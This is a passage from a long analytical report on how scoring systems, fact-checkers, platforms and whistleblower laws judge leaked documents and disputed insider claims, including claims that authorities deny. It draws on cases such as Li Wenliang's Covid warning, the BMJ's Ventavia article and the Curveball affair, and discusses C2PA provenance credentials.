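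Such forgeries leave the people they name to disprove them. Navalny could not release Satter's original, and Citizen Lab notes that theft victims may be unwilling to publish more of their papers, or may have no right to. A hospital is in a stronger position than Navalny was. If someone had added ten deaths to a genuine list, the hospital could let an independent inspector compare the two versions, and a refusal would be some reason to doubt its denial.

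Tainted leaks are a good reason for scoring systems to rate each document separately. If a system had rated CyberBerkut's release as a whole, the authentic files would have raised the score of the false one. Tainted leaks also justify some suspicion of screenshots, though the nurse's site might also post screenshots to hide the recipient's name from the public.

### Signed histories and the people who cannot use them

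Provenance credentials are meant to build authentication into a file from the start. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found, maintains the main standard. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or editing program writes statements about a file, called assertions, such as when the device recorded it and what edits followed. The program adds a hash of the content and signs the package, known as a manifest. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, and any change to the content or the statements breaks the match.

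A valid credential shows which program or device signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA stresses that this does not make the content true. If the nurse photographed a forged ward register with a compliant camera, the photograph would still have a valid credential.

Most leaked material has no credential. Young and colleagues explain that the C2PA standard covers text only in certain file types, such as PDFs and Office documents. Photographs seldom have a credential either. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checked 6,845 images from news sites. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of them, or 0.22 per cent, had a credential by July 2026. OpenAI had signed six of the 15.

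A leaker whose file does have a credential may need to remove it to stay anonymous. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells an invented case from the human-rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker enters her name when she installs editing software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later tries to send a press-freedom group an anonymous clip of managers confronting workers, but the file contains her name.

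Removing the credential may not be enough, because some files also have an invisible watermark that lets software find a stored copy of the manifest. This helps against forgers who delete the label from an AI-generated image, but C2PA acknowledges that the watermark may also lead to an earlier manifest containing details the creator had deleted. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, war crimes investigators leave their name off their footage, but their editing tool still signs it with the same signature that appears on work they published openly. So few people in the region use the tool that the match identifies them.

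Cryptography could reduce this conflict. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes a newsroom that holds a signed video from a confidential source and wants to share it without revealing the signer; a photographer who wants to prove a link to a news agency without giving a name; and an agency that prefers not to know the name, so that no court can compel it to disclose one. Group signatures, which cryptographers proposed in 1991, can show that some member of a group signed a file without showing which. The nurse would still need a hospital, union or newsroom to set up such a group beforehand.

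Human-rights groups warn that people will treat a missing credential as a sign of falsehood. WITNESS (2025) fears that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks signed metadata, and that people who speak out might have to choose "between visibility and safety" if platforms demand information that is risky to share. WITNESS does not oppose the technology. At the July 2026 launch of its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, the presenter called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, and asked for safeguards against surveillance.

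C2PA responds that credentials are optional and that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. Its guidance says some creators have legitimate reasons not to use credentials, and that viewers should not dismiss their work for lacking them. But in its explainer, C2PA begins its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials with "Maybe." The World Privacy Forum, a research group, argues that missing credentials can lower trust regardless of what the designers intend.

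WITNESS fears that people will treat a missing credential as a sign of forgery. There is little reason to do so now, because 99.8 per cent of news photographs have no credential. The inference will become more tempting as more cameras and newsrooms adopt the standard. California law will encourage this by requiring large platforms to display certain provenance data from January 2027. People with old phones, pirated software or a reason to hide will then make up a larger share of those without credentials, along with forgers.

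Young and colleagues, who support the standard, recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results. They say an ordinary camera working offline cannot produce such results, which would exclude many people who film in secret. They urge more research on how to display results, so that viewers do not dismiss authentic media for lacking a credential. Their report also describes "reversal attacks", which make genuine material look synthetic. Someone trying to discredit the nurse's photograph could make a trivial change with an AI tool, let the tool label it as AI-edited, and circulate that copy.

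### Rules about how material was obtained

Some platforms have acted against leaked material because of how people obtained it, without judging whether it was genuine. In June 2020 Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that archives leaks, published about 269 gigabytes of files that a hacker had taken from a company hosting websites for US police agencies. Twitter banned the group's account under its rule on hacked material and blocked links to its site. An association of the affected agencies had already confirmed internally that the files were real, but the rule applied to hacked material whether or not it was genuine.

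In October 2020 Twitter applied the same rule to a newspaper, the New York Post, which had published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, had apparently left at a repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the story, citing both hacked material and the private contact details in the images, and locked the Post out of its account for about two weeks. Nobody had shown that a hack took place. Within two days Twitter changed the rule so that it would remove hacked material only if the hackers or their associates posted it, and would label other posts containing it. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, said that blocking the links had been wrong, but the company kept its ban on Distributed Denial of Secrets.

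The Post had published only images of the emails, so readers could not test the signatures. Before the end of the month, a security researcher, Robert Graham, obtained the raw file of the best-known message and verified it. In 2022 the Washington Post asked two experts, including Matthew Green, to examine a copy of the laptop's drive. They verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails. They could not verify most of the remaining data, and found that other people had added files to the drive. The emails with valid signatures deserved a high score, and the rest should have been left undecided, but Twitter's rule allowed for neither.

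In September 2024 the journalist Ken Klippenstein published a 271-page dossier on J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president. Donald Trump's campaign had compiled it while vetting Vance, and US officials blamed Iranian hackers for stealing the campaign's files. The dossier's authenticity was never seriously in doubt. Several large newspapers had received it and decided not to publish it. X, formerly Twitter, suspended Klippenstein and blocked links to the dossier, saying it contained Vance's home addresses and most of his Social Security number. X's owner, Elon Musk, had earlier condemned the blocking of the New York Post story. Meta and Google also restricted the dossier. X restored Klippenstein's account in October.

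Rules on hacked material have good reasons behind them, since foreign states steal documents and time their release to suit themselves, and stolen files often expose bystanders. A platform can protect bystanders by asking the publisher to black out addresses and patients' names, as the nurse's editor should do anyway. A rule on theft is harder to apply, because moderators rarely know when a file first appears whether it came from a hacker or an insider. The nurse opened the records with a valid password, but the hospital could call the copying a hack, and a moderator could not quickly disprove this.

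Wikipedia rates the publisher of a leaked document. In a public list of frequently discussed sources, its editors rate WikiLeaks "generally unreliable", citing concerns that it does not adequately authenticate its documents and that some could be altered. Editors may cite a WikiLeaks document as a primary source if a reliable source discusses it. The rule is sensible for volunteers who cannot run forensic checks, but it treats an email with a valid signature the same as an unsigned memo.

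### Dismissing a true document as fake

Because forgeries exist, people can dismiss genuine evidence as forged, a benefit that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call "the liar's dividend". According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lawyers for Tesla argued that a court should not rely on recorded remarks by Elon Musk because they could be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling.

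In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured the effect in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read a report and others watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false, and the rest read no reply. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

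Denials of written reports increased support for the politician. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. Support rose among the politician's own party, independents and the opposing party. In the fifth experiment, 44 per cent of those who read no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read one. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief, so some people may have supported the politician more without doubting the story.

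Denials of videos raised support in only one of four comparisons, in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had by then heard more about deepfakes, or that the recent elections had strengthened partisan feeling. AI-generated video has improved greatly since, so the advantage of video may have shrunk.

Most leaked documents are text, which was the easiest kind of evidence to dismiss in the experiments. But the experiments differ somewhat from a leak. The researchers removed most signs of which outlet had reported the story, and the scandals concerned remarks, with no records to examine. The reporters did not answer the invented denials, whereas the nurse's site could publish more pages in response to the ministry.

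Alleging misinformation brought the politicians more support than apologising. The gain over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance, so a hospital might do as well to call a leaked document untrue as to call it forged. Neither statement requires evidence, so a scoring system should not mark a document down because of a bare denial. It should give more weight to a ministry that identifies the altered page and lets someone inspect the original.

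Fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gains in a further experiment by Schiff and colleagues, according to a summary of their work. Fact-checkers can often establish what a politician said by finding a recording, but they may need a hospital's own files to establish how many patients died, and the hospital decides who sees those files.

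## What happens to a true claim that the authorities deny?

A scoring system will probably mark a true claim as false if the authorities deny it. Developers build and test the system on claims already labeled true or false, and they mostly take the labels from official statements, expert consensus or fact-checkers who rely on both. If a nurse's count of deaths is right but no authority has accepted it, the labeled claims either leave it out or list it as false. The system can then score the nurse's claim correctly only by departing from the labels it was given.

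### Where the answers come from

Research on detecting rumours shows this dependence. Computer scientists train software to recognise false posts by their wording, their authors or the way they spread, and the training requires thousands of posts already sorted into true and false. A widely used Chinese collection holds 4,664 posts from Weibo, a social network similar to X. According to *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), 2,313 of them are false rumours that Weibo's official fact-checking platform debunked, and the other 2,351 come from mainstream news sources. A newer collection takes another 3,034 false rumours from the same fact-checking platform. *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) described the older collection as the only published one for Weibo and listed six earlier studies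 that had used it.

Sina, the company behind Weibo, has a platform where users report suspicious posts and a committee of trusted users examines them, according to *An Event Correlation Filtering Method for Fake News Detection* (2020). That paper took its examples of real news from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. *CED* (2018) instead used ordinary posts that nobody had reported to Sina as rumours. A post could therefore count as reliable because a state agency published it or because nobody had reported it.

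Most of the 2,313 rumours in the collection are probably false, and software that learns to spot them is useful. But *RumorLens* (2022) describes Sina's centre as handling "illegal messages including suspected rumors", and lists harm to the government among the reasons for dealing with rumours quickly. A post about deaths that a health ministry denies could easily end up on the centre's list, and the collection has no label for a rumour that later proved true. Two common English collections, drawn from Twitter, would suit such a post better because they have separate labels for true and unverified rumours.

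Software trained on a list of debunked posts learns what those posts have in common. If many of them accuse an official or cite an unnamed insider, the software may mark down the next post that does either, whatever its evidence. Language models may have learned a similar bias from ordinary text, since they tend to rank government sources first.

Western rating companies also depend on authorities when they cannot judge a subject themselves. In an exchange of letters that NewsGuard published as *AIER.org*, its co-chief executive Steven Brill wrote that "we are journalists, not doctors" and that the staff rely on experts for health claims. This is the right policy for most health claims. Many research teams have tested whether vaccines cause autism, for example, and a rater who overruled them would almost certainly be wrong.

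A consensus deserves trust because many people with different interests have checked the same claim. Nobody has done that for a claim about deaths on one hospital ward. The only authorities with an opinion are the hospital and the ministry, and both are defending themselves. A rater who treats their denial as a consensus gives one side's word as much weight as a whole research literature.

Errors can also pass from one fact-checker to another. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, had hosted the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 open letter against lockdowns. NewsGuard wrote in its rating of the institute's site that none of the three scientists behind the letter had published peer-reviewed research on Covid-19 at the time. One of them had published such research in the medical journal JAMA nearly five months earlier. NewsGuard had relied on an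 article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact that made the same mistake, and promised a correction when AIER pointed it out. A program that counted verdicts would have found two fact-checkers in agreement, although NewsGuard had not checked the claim independently.

### Right 86.5 per cent of the time

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims that contradict officials are true, and a scorer reduces the reach of 90 per cent of the false claims and 80 per cent of the true ones. These figures are illustrative, because measuring the real ones would require knowing which disputed claims are true.

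| | Demoted | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False claims | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| All claims | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The scorer is right about 855 false claims and 10 true ones, or 86.5 per cent of the total, but it demotes 40 of the 50 true claims. An editor who looked through the 895 demoted claims might well be satisfied, because fewer than one in twenty of them are true.

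Accuracy is a poor measure here because true claims are rare. A rule that demoted all 1,000 claims would be right 95 per cent of the time but would hide every true one. A scorer that demoted 40 per cent of the true claims instead of 80 per cent would hide half as many, but its accuracy would rise only from 86.5 to 88.5 per cent. A reader also learns very little from a demotion, which lowers the chance that a claim is true only from 5 to 4.5 per cent.

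A real developer does not know which 50 claims are true. If the answer key is based on what officials say, it lists all 1,000 as false, and the scorer appears to be right 89.5 per cent of the time. The 40 true claims the scorer hid count as successes and the 10 it left alone count as mistakes, so a developer who tried to fix the mistakes would hide those 10 as well.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims that the authorities deny are true, and a scorer demotes 80% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. It would demote 40 true claims and 855 false ones, or about 21 falsehoods for every truth, which is worthwhile if the falsehoods are fake cures. The tradeoff worsens as the share of true claims rises. If 300 of the 1,000 were true, the same scorer would demote 240 of them, along with 630 falsehoods. Claims from insiders with documents are probably true more often than anonymous posts are, so a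 scorer tuned on anonymous posts may do the most damage when an insider comes forward.

### A doctor's warning in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of former classmates that doctors had diagnosed seven cases of SARS linked to a local seafood market. SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003. In a second message that day he wrote that tests had confirmed a coronavirus but had not yet identified its type. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, has translated both messages. Police summoned Li on 3 January, according to Taiwan News, and reprimanded him for spreading rumours. They also announced that they had dealt with eight people for posting false information.

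Li's first message was literally false, because the patients had a new disease, Covid-19, caused by a virus related to the one that causes SARS. A claim-level score that checked the wording against the official account would have marked the message false, which was technically correct. But the message was right about what mattered to other doctors, that a dangerous infection was spreading from the market, and his second message had already dealt with the error.

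Li posted a patient's test report with his warning, and within a day, on 31 December, Wuhan's own health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia linked to the same market. Before the police summoned him, anyone who compared the two could have seen that he had not invented the outbreak.

In late January 2020 China's Supreme People's Court published an article arguing that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour". Li Wenliang died of Covid-19 on 7 February. On 19 March state investigators concluded that the police summons was not appropriate, according to Cui (2020), *Li Wenliang police summons 'not appropriate', special investigation says*, in the state newspaper China Daily. Wuhan's police apologised and withdrew the reprimand within hours, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). China Media Project (2020),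 which studies the Chinese press, noted that the investigators called the police's conduct improper but went little further.

The official verdict on Li changed after about eleven weeks, but the labels in a dataset of posts change only if someone revises them. *RumorLens* uses 936 suspected rumours that Sina's centre handled from 27 December 2019, three days before Li's warning. Li wrote in a private group on another app, so the dataset would not include his own messages, but it might include Weibo posts that repeated his warning.

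### The origin of Covid-19

The dispute over where the virus came from is a different problem, because nobody yet knows the answer. People often confuse the theory that scientists engineered the virus with the theory that a virus, possibly a natural one, escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

In February 2021 Facebook expanded the list of Covid-19 claims it removed, according to an Associated Press report published by WTTW, *Facebook Won't Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made*. The list included the claim that the virus was man-made. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, reports that the company dropped that item in late May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from health experts. Experts had become less willing to rule out a laboratory origin, though they had not established that the virus was man-made.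 A rule that only allowed a claim to stay up or come down could not reflect that change.

Scientists and most of the news media dismissed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak for more than a year, although nobody had identified the source of the virus, according to Poynter (2021), the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact. Facebook took down posts making the claim. PolitiFact had given its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to a virologist who said the virus came from a laboratory.

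Under NewsGuard's written standard, the theory that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory was unsubstantiated, not false, but the company's analysts did not always follow that standard. In June 2021 NewsGuard reviewed its labels for 246 websites that had mentioned the virus's origins and found errors in 21 of them. Analysts had called the leak a "conspiracy theory" in some labels and, in others, lumped it together with the claim that the virus was man-made, which NewsGuard considered false. The company apologised and corrected all 21. It said that no site had received a failing grade solely because of the theory.

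In a letter about its ratings, NewsGuard (2024) said that it had "never given a site a lower score for publishing the lab leak theory". This is a stronger claim than the 2021 statement, since a site can lose points without failing. Outsiders cannot easily test this claim. AIER, which has its own dispute with NewsGuard, complains that the company published neither the full results of the review nor a list of the corrections.

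The origin of the COVID-19 virus is still uncertain. Many scientists think that it spread naturally from animals, and US intelligence agencies have disagreed with one another. The Trump administration treats a laboratory leak as established. A scorer that relied on the US government's position would have switched from lowering the scores of sources that supported the leak theory to lowering the scores of its critics, even though the published evidence changed much less than that position did.

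### Facebook's label on a medical journal

On 2 November 2021 the BMJ, a leading British medical journal, published *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial* (Thacker, 2021), about the trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Its main source, Brook Jackson, had worked for two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the trial's 153 sites. She accused Ventavia of falsifying data, letting staff see who had received the vaccine, and following up slowly when patients fell ill. On 25 September 2020 she emailed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day.

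Jackson gave Thacker dozens of documents, photographs, recordings and emails to support her account. A Ventavia executive admits on one recording that the company could not count the errors in its paperwork. A list of tasks from early August, before Jackson joined, includes speaking to three members of staff about "falsifying data". Two former employees, whom the BMJ did not name, confirmed the broad outline of the complaint. A former official who had attended one of the recorded meetings texted Jackson that she had been "spot on".

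Eight days later Lead Stories (2021), a US company that Facebook's owner Meta pays to fact-check posts, concluded that the BMJ had not revealed flaws that would disqualify the trial, and that Pfizer and the FDA had not ignored the complaint. It relied mainly on statements from Pfizer, Ventavia and the FDA, and on medical experts who said the claims were not serious enough to discredit the data. One expert, Douglas Drevets, a professor of medicine, suggested that Pfizer repeat its analysis without Ventavia's patients.

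Facebook then attached a "Missing context" warning to the article. *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), written by two members of the journal's staff, reports that some readers told the BMJ they could not share the article, and that the administrators of one private group received a message calling it "partly false". In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the journal's editors called the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". They complained that it identified no factual error and that its web address contained "hoax-alert", according to the BMJ's summary, *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*.

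The fact-checkers' answer has some merit. Miller (2021) pointed out in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* that the BMJ's headline did not mention that the complaint concerned only three of 153 sites, and that opponents of vaccination were presenting the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. The BMJ also wrote to Pfizer, Ventavia and the FDA only after publication, so they had no chance to reply beforehand. The fact-checkers also caught one false denial. Ventavia claimed that Jackson had not worked on the Pfizer trial, but Lead Stories pointed to an email welcoming her to the trial team.

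The rest of Miller's answer was about Jackson. He noted that she had a certificate from a 30-hour course and had criticised, in tweets, an episode of Sesame Street in which Big Bird got a Covid-19 vaccine. Her opinion of the episode had no bearing on whether the recording was genuine. Coombes and Davies replied that she had more than 15 years' experience in clinical research and that she wrote the tweets after the BMJ's investigation.

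The two sides were mostly assessing different claims. The BMJ had good evidence that one contractor had run its sites badly, but this was poor evidence against the vaccine, because Ventavia had enrolled just over 1,000 of some 44,000 participants when Jackson complained, and studies outside the trial had since confirmed that the vaccine worked. The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation* reports that, according to a former employee, Ventavia went on to recruit many more participants, and that Pfizer did not answer when the journal asked whether it had included their data. Scoring each claim separately could have distinguished the two, but a warning on the link applied to both.

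Miller said that the label did not restrict the article's traffic. He had earlier told the journal that this was his understanding but that he might be wrong, so the company that chose the label was not sure what effect it had. Meta sent the BMJ back to Lead Stories to appeal, which meant asking the fact-checker to overrule itself. A smaller publisher, such as the nurse's site, would have had little chance of being heard, because it could not have expected newspapers to notice a letter to Zuckerberg.

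Meta also restricted a source of expert consensus. In October 2021, Meta's Instagram stopped users from tagging Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews of medical evidence doctors rely on. Cochrane never received an explanation and suspected that its review of the drug ivermectin had triggered Instagram's software. Lead Stories had no part in the decision and had reported it to Meta as a mistake.

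Jackson also sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. The government intervened to end the case, arguing that it lacked merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public-health policy. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in the court's opinion that the government keeps control of such claims under the Act, even when the person who brought them objects. The court also rejected Jackson's claim that Ventavia had illegally retaliated against her. Reiss (2026), in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld*, explained that breaches of a trial's rules do not by themselves amount to fraud against the government.

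No court has held a trial on whether Jackson's account of the three sites was accurate. Software that searched for the outcome would find a fact-checker's warning, a government filing that used the word "misinformation" and a dismissed lawsuit. It could easily count these as three verdicts against her, although none of them involved a test of the recordings or the task list.

### Whistleblowers whose claims were false

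Many people who claim to be whistleblowers are mistaken or lying. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company wrote that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and kept well-paid orders from those who would work for less. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. Pringle (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, condemned the practice and said he would fire anyone who thought it acceptable. Uber Eats also denied doing anything of the kind.

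The denials were right. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how reporter Casey Newton asked the man for proof and received an Uber Eats badge and an 18-page technical paper. Google's software found Google's hidden watermark in the badge. The paper supported every accusation in the post, including those unrelated to the paper's subject. An engineer who had worked in the industry told Newton that companies do not write such things down. The man could not name a colleague who would confirm his story, and he ended the conversation when Newton asked for his name.

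A source with a long record can still make a false claim. Alexander Smirnov had been an FBI informant for about ten years when he told the bureau in 2020 that executives of a Ukrainian energy company had paid bribes to Joe Biden and his son. Republicans in Congress later promoted the report as coming from a trusted source. Smirnov's travel records and messages showed that he first met the executives after Biden had left office as vice-president, and in December 2024 he pleaded guilty to making the story up.

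Other cases remain unresolved. Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who left Hong Kong for the United States in 2020 and presented herself as a whistleblower, claimed that China had made the Covid-19 virus in a laboratory. Other virologists found that her papers did not support this. PolitiFact withdrew its "Pants on Fire" rating of her claim in May 2021 because scientists' assurances that nobody could have manipulated the virus were "now more widely disputed", according to *PolitiFact Quietly Retracts 'Pants On Fire' Lab Leak Fact Check* by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation. The withdrawal did not make her claim true, and a rating of "unsupported" would have been accurate from the start.

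| Source | Evidence others could check early on | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Li Wenliang | A patient's test report | The health commission's notice the next day |
| Brook Jackson | Recordings, emails and a task list older than her job | Two former employees |
| Reddit user | A badge with an AI watermark | None |
| Alexander Smirnov | Travel records that contradicted him | None |
| Li-Meng Yan | Published genetic data | Very little |

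The speaker's standing would have been a poor guide to which of these claims were true. Smirnov had the best record with the authorities, and Jackson had lasted two weeks in her job. The accused party's denial would not have helped either, since Ventavia's firm statement about Jackson's role was untrue and the delivery companies' equally firm statements were true. It was more useful to ask whether any of the evidence existed before the dispute began, whether someone else with access told the same story, and whether the source would answer further questions.

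These questions take time to answer, and some of the answers were available only to a reporter or an investigator. An honest source may also fail them. The nurse may be the only person who has seen the full list of deaths, and may refuse to name a colleague to protect them. The right early verdict in such a case is "undecided", as it is for the Reddit post in its first hours.

### Officials shaped the news before software did

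In his 1967 essay *Whose Side Are We On?*, the sociologist Howard Becker argued that people in any organisation with ranks take it for granted that those at the top have "the right to define the way things really are". He called this the hierarchy of credibility. For example, a hospital director's account of a ward counts for more than a nurse's, and a nurse's for more than a patient's, before anyone has looked at the ward.

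Becker argued that hospitals, prisons and schools often fail at what they exist to do, so the people in charge have to keep explaining the failure away. This is a reason to distrust their denials. He also noted that colleagues accuse a researcher of bias for believing the prisoners, but seldom for believing the warden. Fact-checkers face the same pressure to side with officials, because a rater who passes a hoax will hear about it at once, while one who marks down a true story about a hospital may never learn of the mistake.

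The political scientist Lance Bennett's 1990 paper *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* tested a related idea on the press. It examined the New York Times's coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The range of opinion in the newspaper widened and narrowed with opposition in Congress. When members of Congress stopped objecting, critics largely disappeared from the coverage, whether or not the public had changed its mind. Bennett called this indexing. It has a democratic justification, since the public elected the members of Congress and not the critics, but it fails when officials of both parties are wrong about the same thing.

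On 8 September 2002, about six months before the US invasion of Iraq, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice-President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day, so the administration was using its own officials' claim as outside confirmation. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were meant for ordinary rockets. Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel of Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain, reported the doubts of lower-ranking intelligence officials, who were also unnamed. After the invasion, US inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

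In May 2004 the New York Times's editors admitted that some of its Iraq coverage was "not as rigorous as it should have been". The Washington Post's media reporter, Howard Kurtz, counted more than 140 front-page articles in his own paper that had focused heavily on the administration's case against Iraq, while sceptical ones often ran inside. *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), by Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, examined 1,434 evening news reports on the three main US television networks. It found that the networks quoted administration officials most often and hardly featured Democrats or anti-war groups. But they did report opposition from abroad, which indexing, the tendency of news to reflect the range of views among a country's own officials, would not predict alone.

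A false whistleblower helped the official case against Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. US analysts had almost no direct access to him, yet the secretary of state used the story at the United Nations in February 2003. Al-Janabi later admitted that he had invented it. Iraq's government, one of the least trustworthy in the world, had truthfully denied the claim. The authorities also disagreed with one another. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase were not authentic. A scorer that deferred to officials would have had to choose which ones to believe.

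This deference predates scoring, but scoring can spread a single judgement much further. Knight Ridder's editors were free to ignore the Times, and their readers got a different account of the tubes. Facebook's users had no such alternative on the platform. An analysis that Coombes and Davies cite found that Lead Stories had done half of the network's fact checks, and its single verdict on the BMJ's article appeared even in private groups of patients. Scores also outlast the dispute that produced them. Researchers were still using the Weibo labels years after the centre had issued them, in a format that does not show who objected at the time.

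Written verdicts are easier to correct than a newsroom's habits. Facebook reversed its rule against claims that Covid-19 was man-made in about three and a half months, with one announcement. NewsGuard searched its labels and found 21 mistakes. By contrast, the Times took more than a year after the invasion of Iraq to publish its editors' note, and no one could count the sceptical articles its reporters never wrote. If a rating company published every verdict it had changed, with the dates, outsiders could begin to estimate how many true claims it had marked down before the authorities accepted them.

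## How do whistleblower laws and hotlines judge an unnamed informant?

Most modern whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believe what they report, whatever their motives, and several allow anonymous reports. But auditors find anonymous allegations less credible than signed ones, and companies confirm a smaller share of them. US police may not stop or search anyone on an anonymous tip alone.

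### From loyalty to reasonable belief

In the early 1900s, Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft forbade US federal employees to approach Congress except through the heads of their departments. Congress responded by passing the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912, which gave civil servants the right to petition Congress and give it information. The Act included no test for whether the information was true. It also let agencies dismiss staff for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service", so an agency could argue that an embarrassing accusation was grounds for dismissal.

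Wayne Kennedy, who worked for a federal anti-poverty agency in Chicago, said publicly that his regional director had tried to bribe a community group's representative with a $100,000 grant. The same director considered the charge that Kennedy had spoken recklessly, and fired him. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974) the Supreme Court allowed this because Kennedy could have a hearing after his dismissal.

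The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set a different test. It protects an employee who discloses information that he or she "reasonably believes" to be evidence of lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an honest and sensible mistake is still protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

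In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a federal appeals court gave officials an advantage that Congress had not. It presumed that public officers do their jobs correctly and lawfully, and wrote that a whistleblower needed "irrefragable proof" to overcome that presumption. Hardly anyone has such proof, because it must be impossible to dispute. Congress overrode the ruling in 2012. Substantial evidence now overcomes the presumption, and employees no longer lose protection for having a bad motive. The test is whether a disinterested observer who knew everything the employee knew or could readily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. If the nurse worked for a US government hospital, an adjudicator would look at the records the nurse had seen and would have little reason to ask about the nurse's standing.

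The UK took longer to stop making protection depend on motive. Its 1998 whistleblowing law protected only disclosures made in "good faith", and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal ruled against a worker who reasonably believed her allegations about her manager but had made them out of personal antagonism. Parliament removed the condition in 2013. A worker must now reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A tribunal can reduce compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith, but cannot refuse protection because of it.

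The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. Its preamble calls their motives irrelevant, and member states must punish those who knowingly report falsehoods. Judging a report by what the person knew at the time works well for warnings like Li Wenliang's, which named the wrong disease but was based on a real test report.

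Under these laws, an informant's protection depends a good deal on whom they tell. Under the EU directive, someone who goes to the press generally has protection only if official channels failed to act in time, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. US privacy rules let a hospital worker give patient records to a health regulator or the worker's own lawyer to report unsafe care, but not to a journalist. The nurse could therefore be in legal trouble for going to a news site, even if the claims about the deaths are true.

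US federal employees have more protection when they talk to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions, and the reporter did not name him. The government fired him after it learned that he was the source. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

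### Reporting without a name

Protection against retaliation helps only after the employer has found out who spoke, which anonymous channels are meant to prevent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the audit committee of every listed company (the board members who oversee its accounts) to set up a route for "confidential, anonymous" concerns about accounting and auditing. *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) cites research suggesting that an anonymous channel can make people less willing to report through any channel.

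The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by paying informants. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money. An informant who wants a reward and anonymity has to act through a lawyer. The informant signs the report form under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer checks the informant's identity, keeps the signed form and certifies the report to the SEC. The lawyer must hand over the form if the SEC suspects a deliberate lie. Otherwise, the SEC learns the informant's name only when it is ready to pay.

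This is close to what an editor does for a confidential source. It also avoids much of the trouble with Objection's plan to collect sources' names, because the informant chooses the lawyer and legal privilege covers their conversations.

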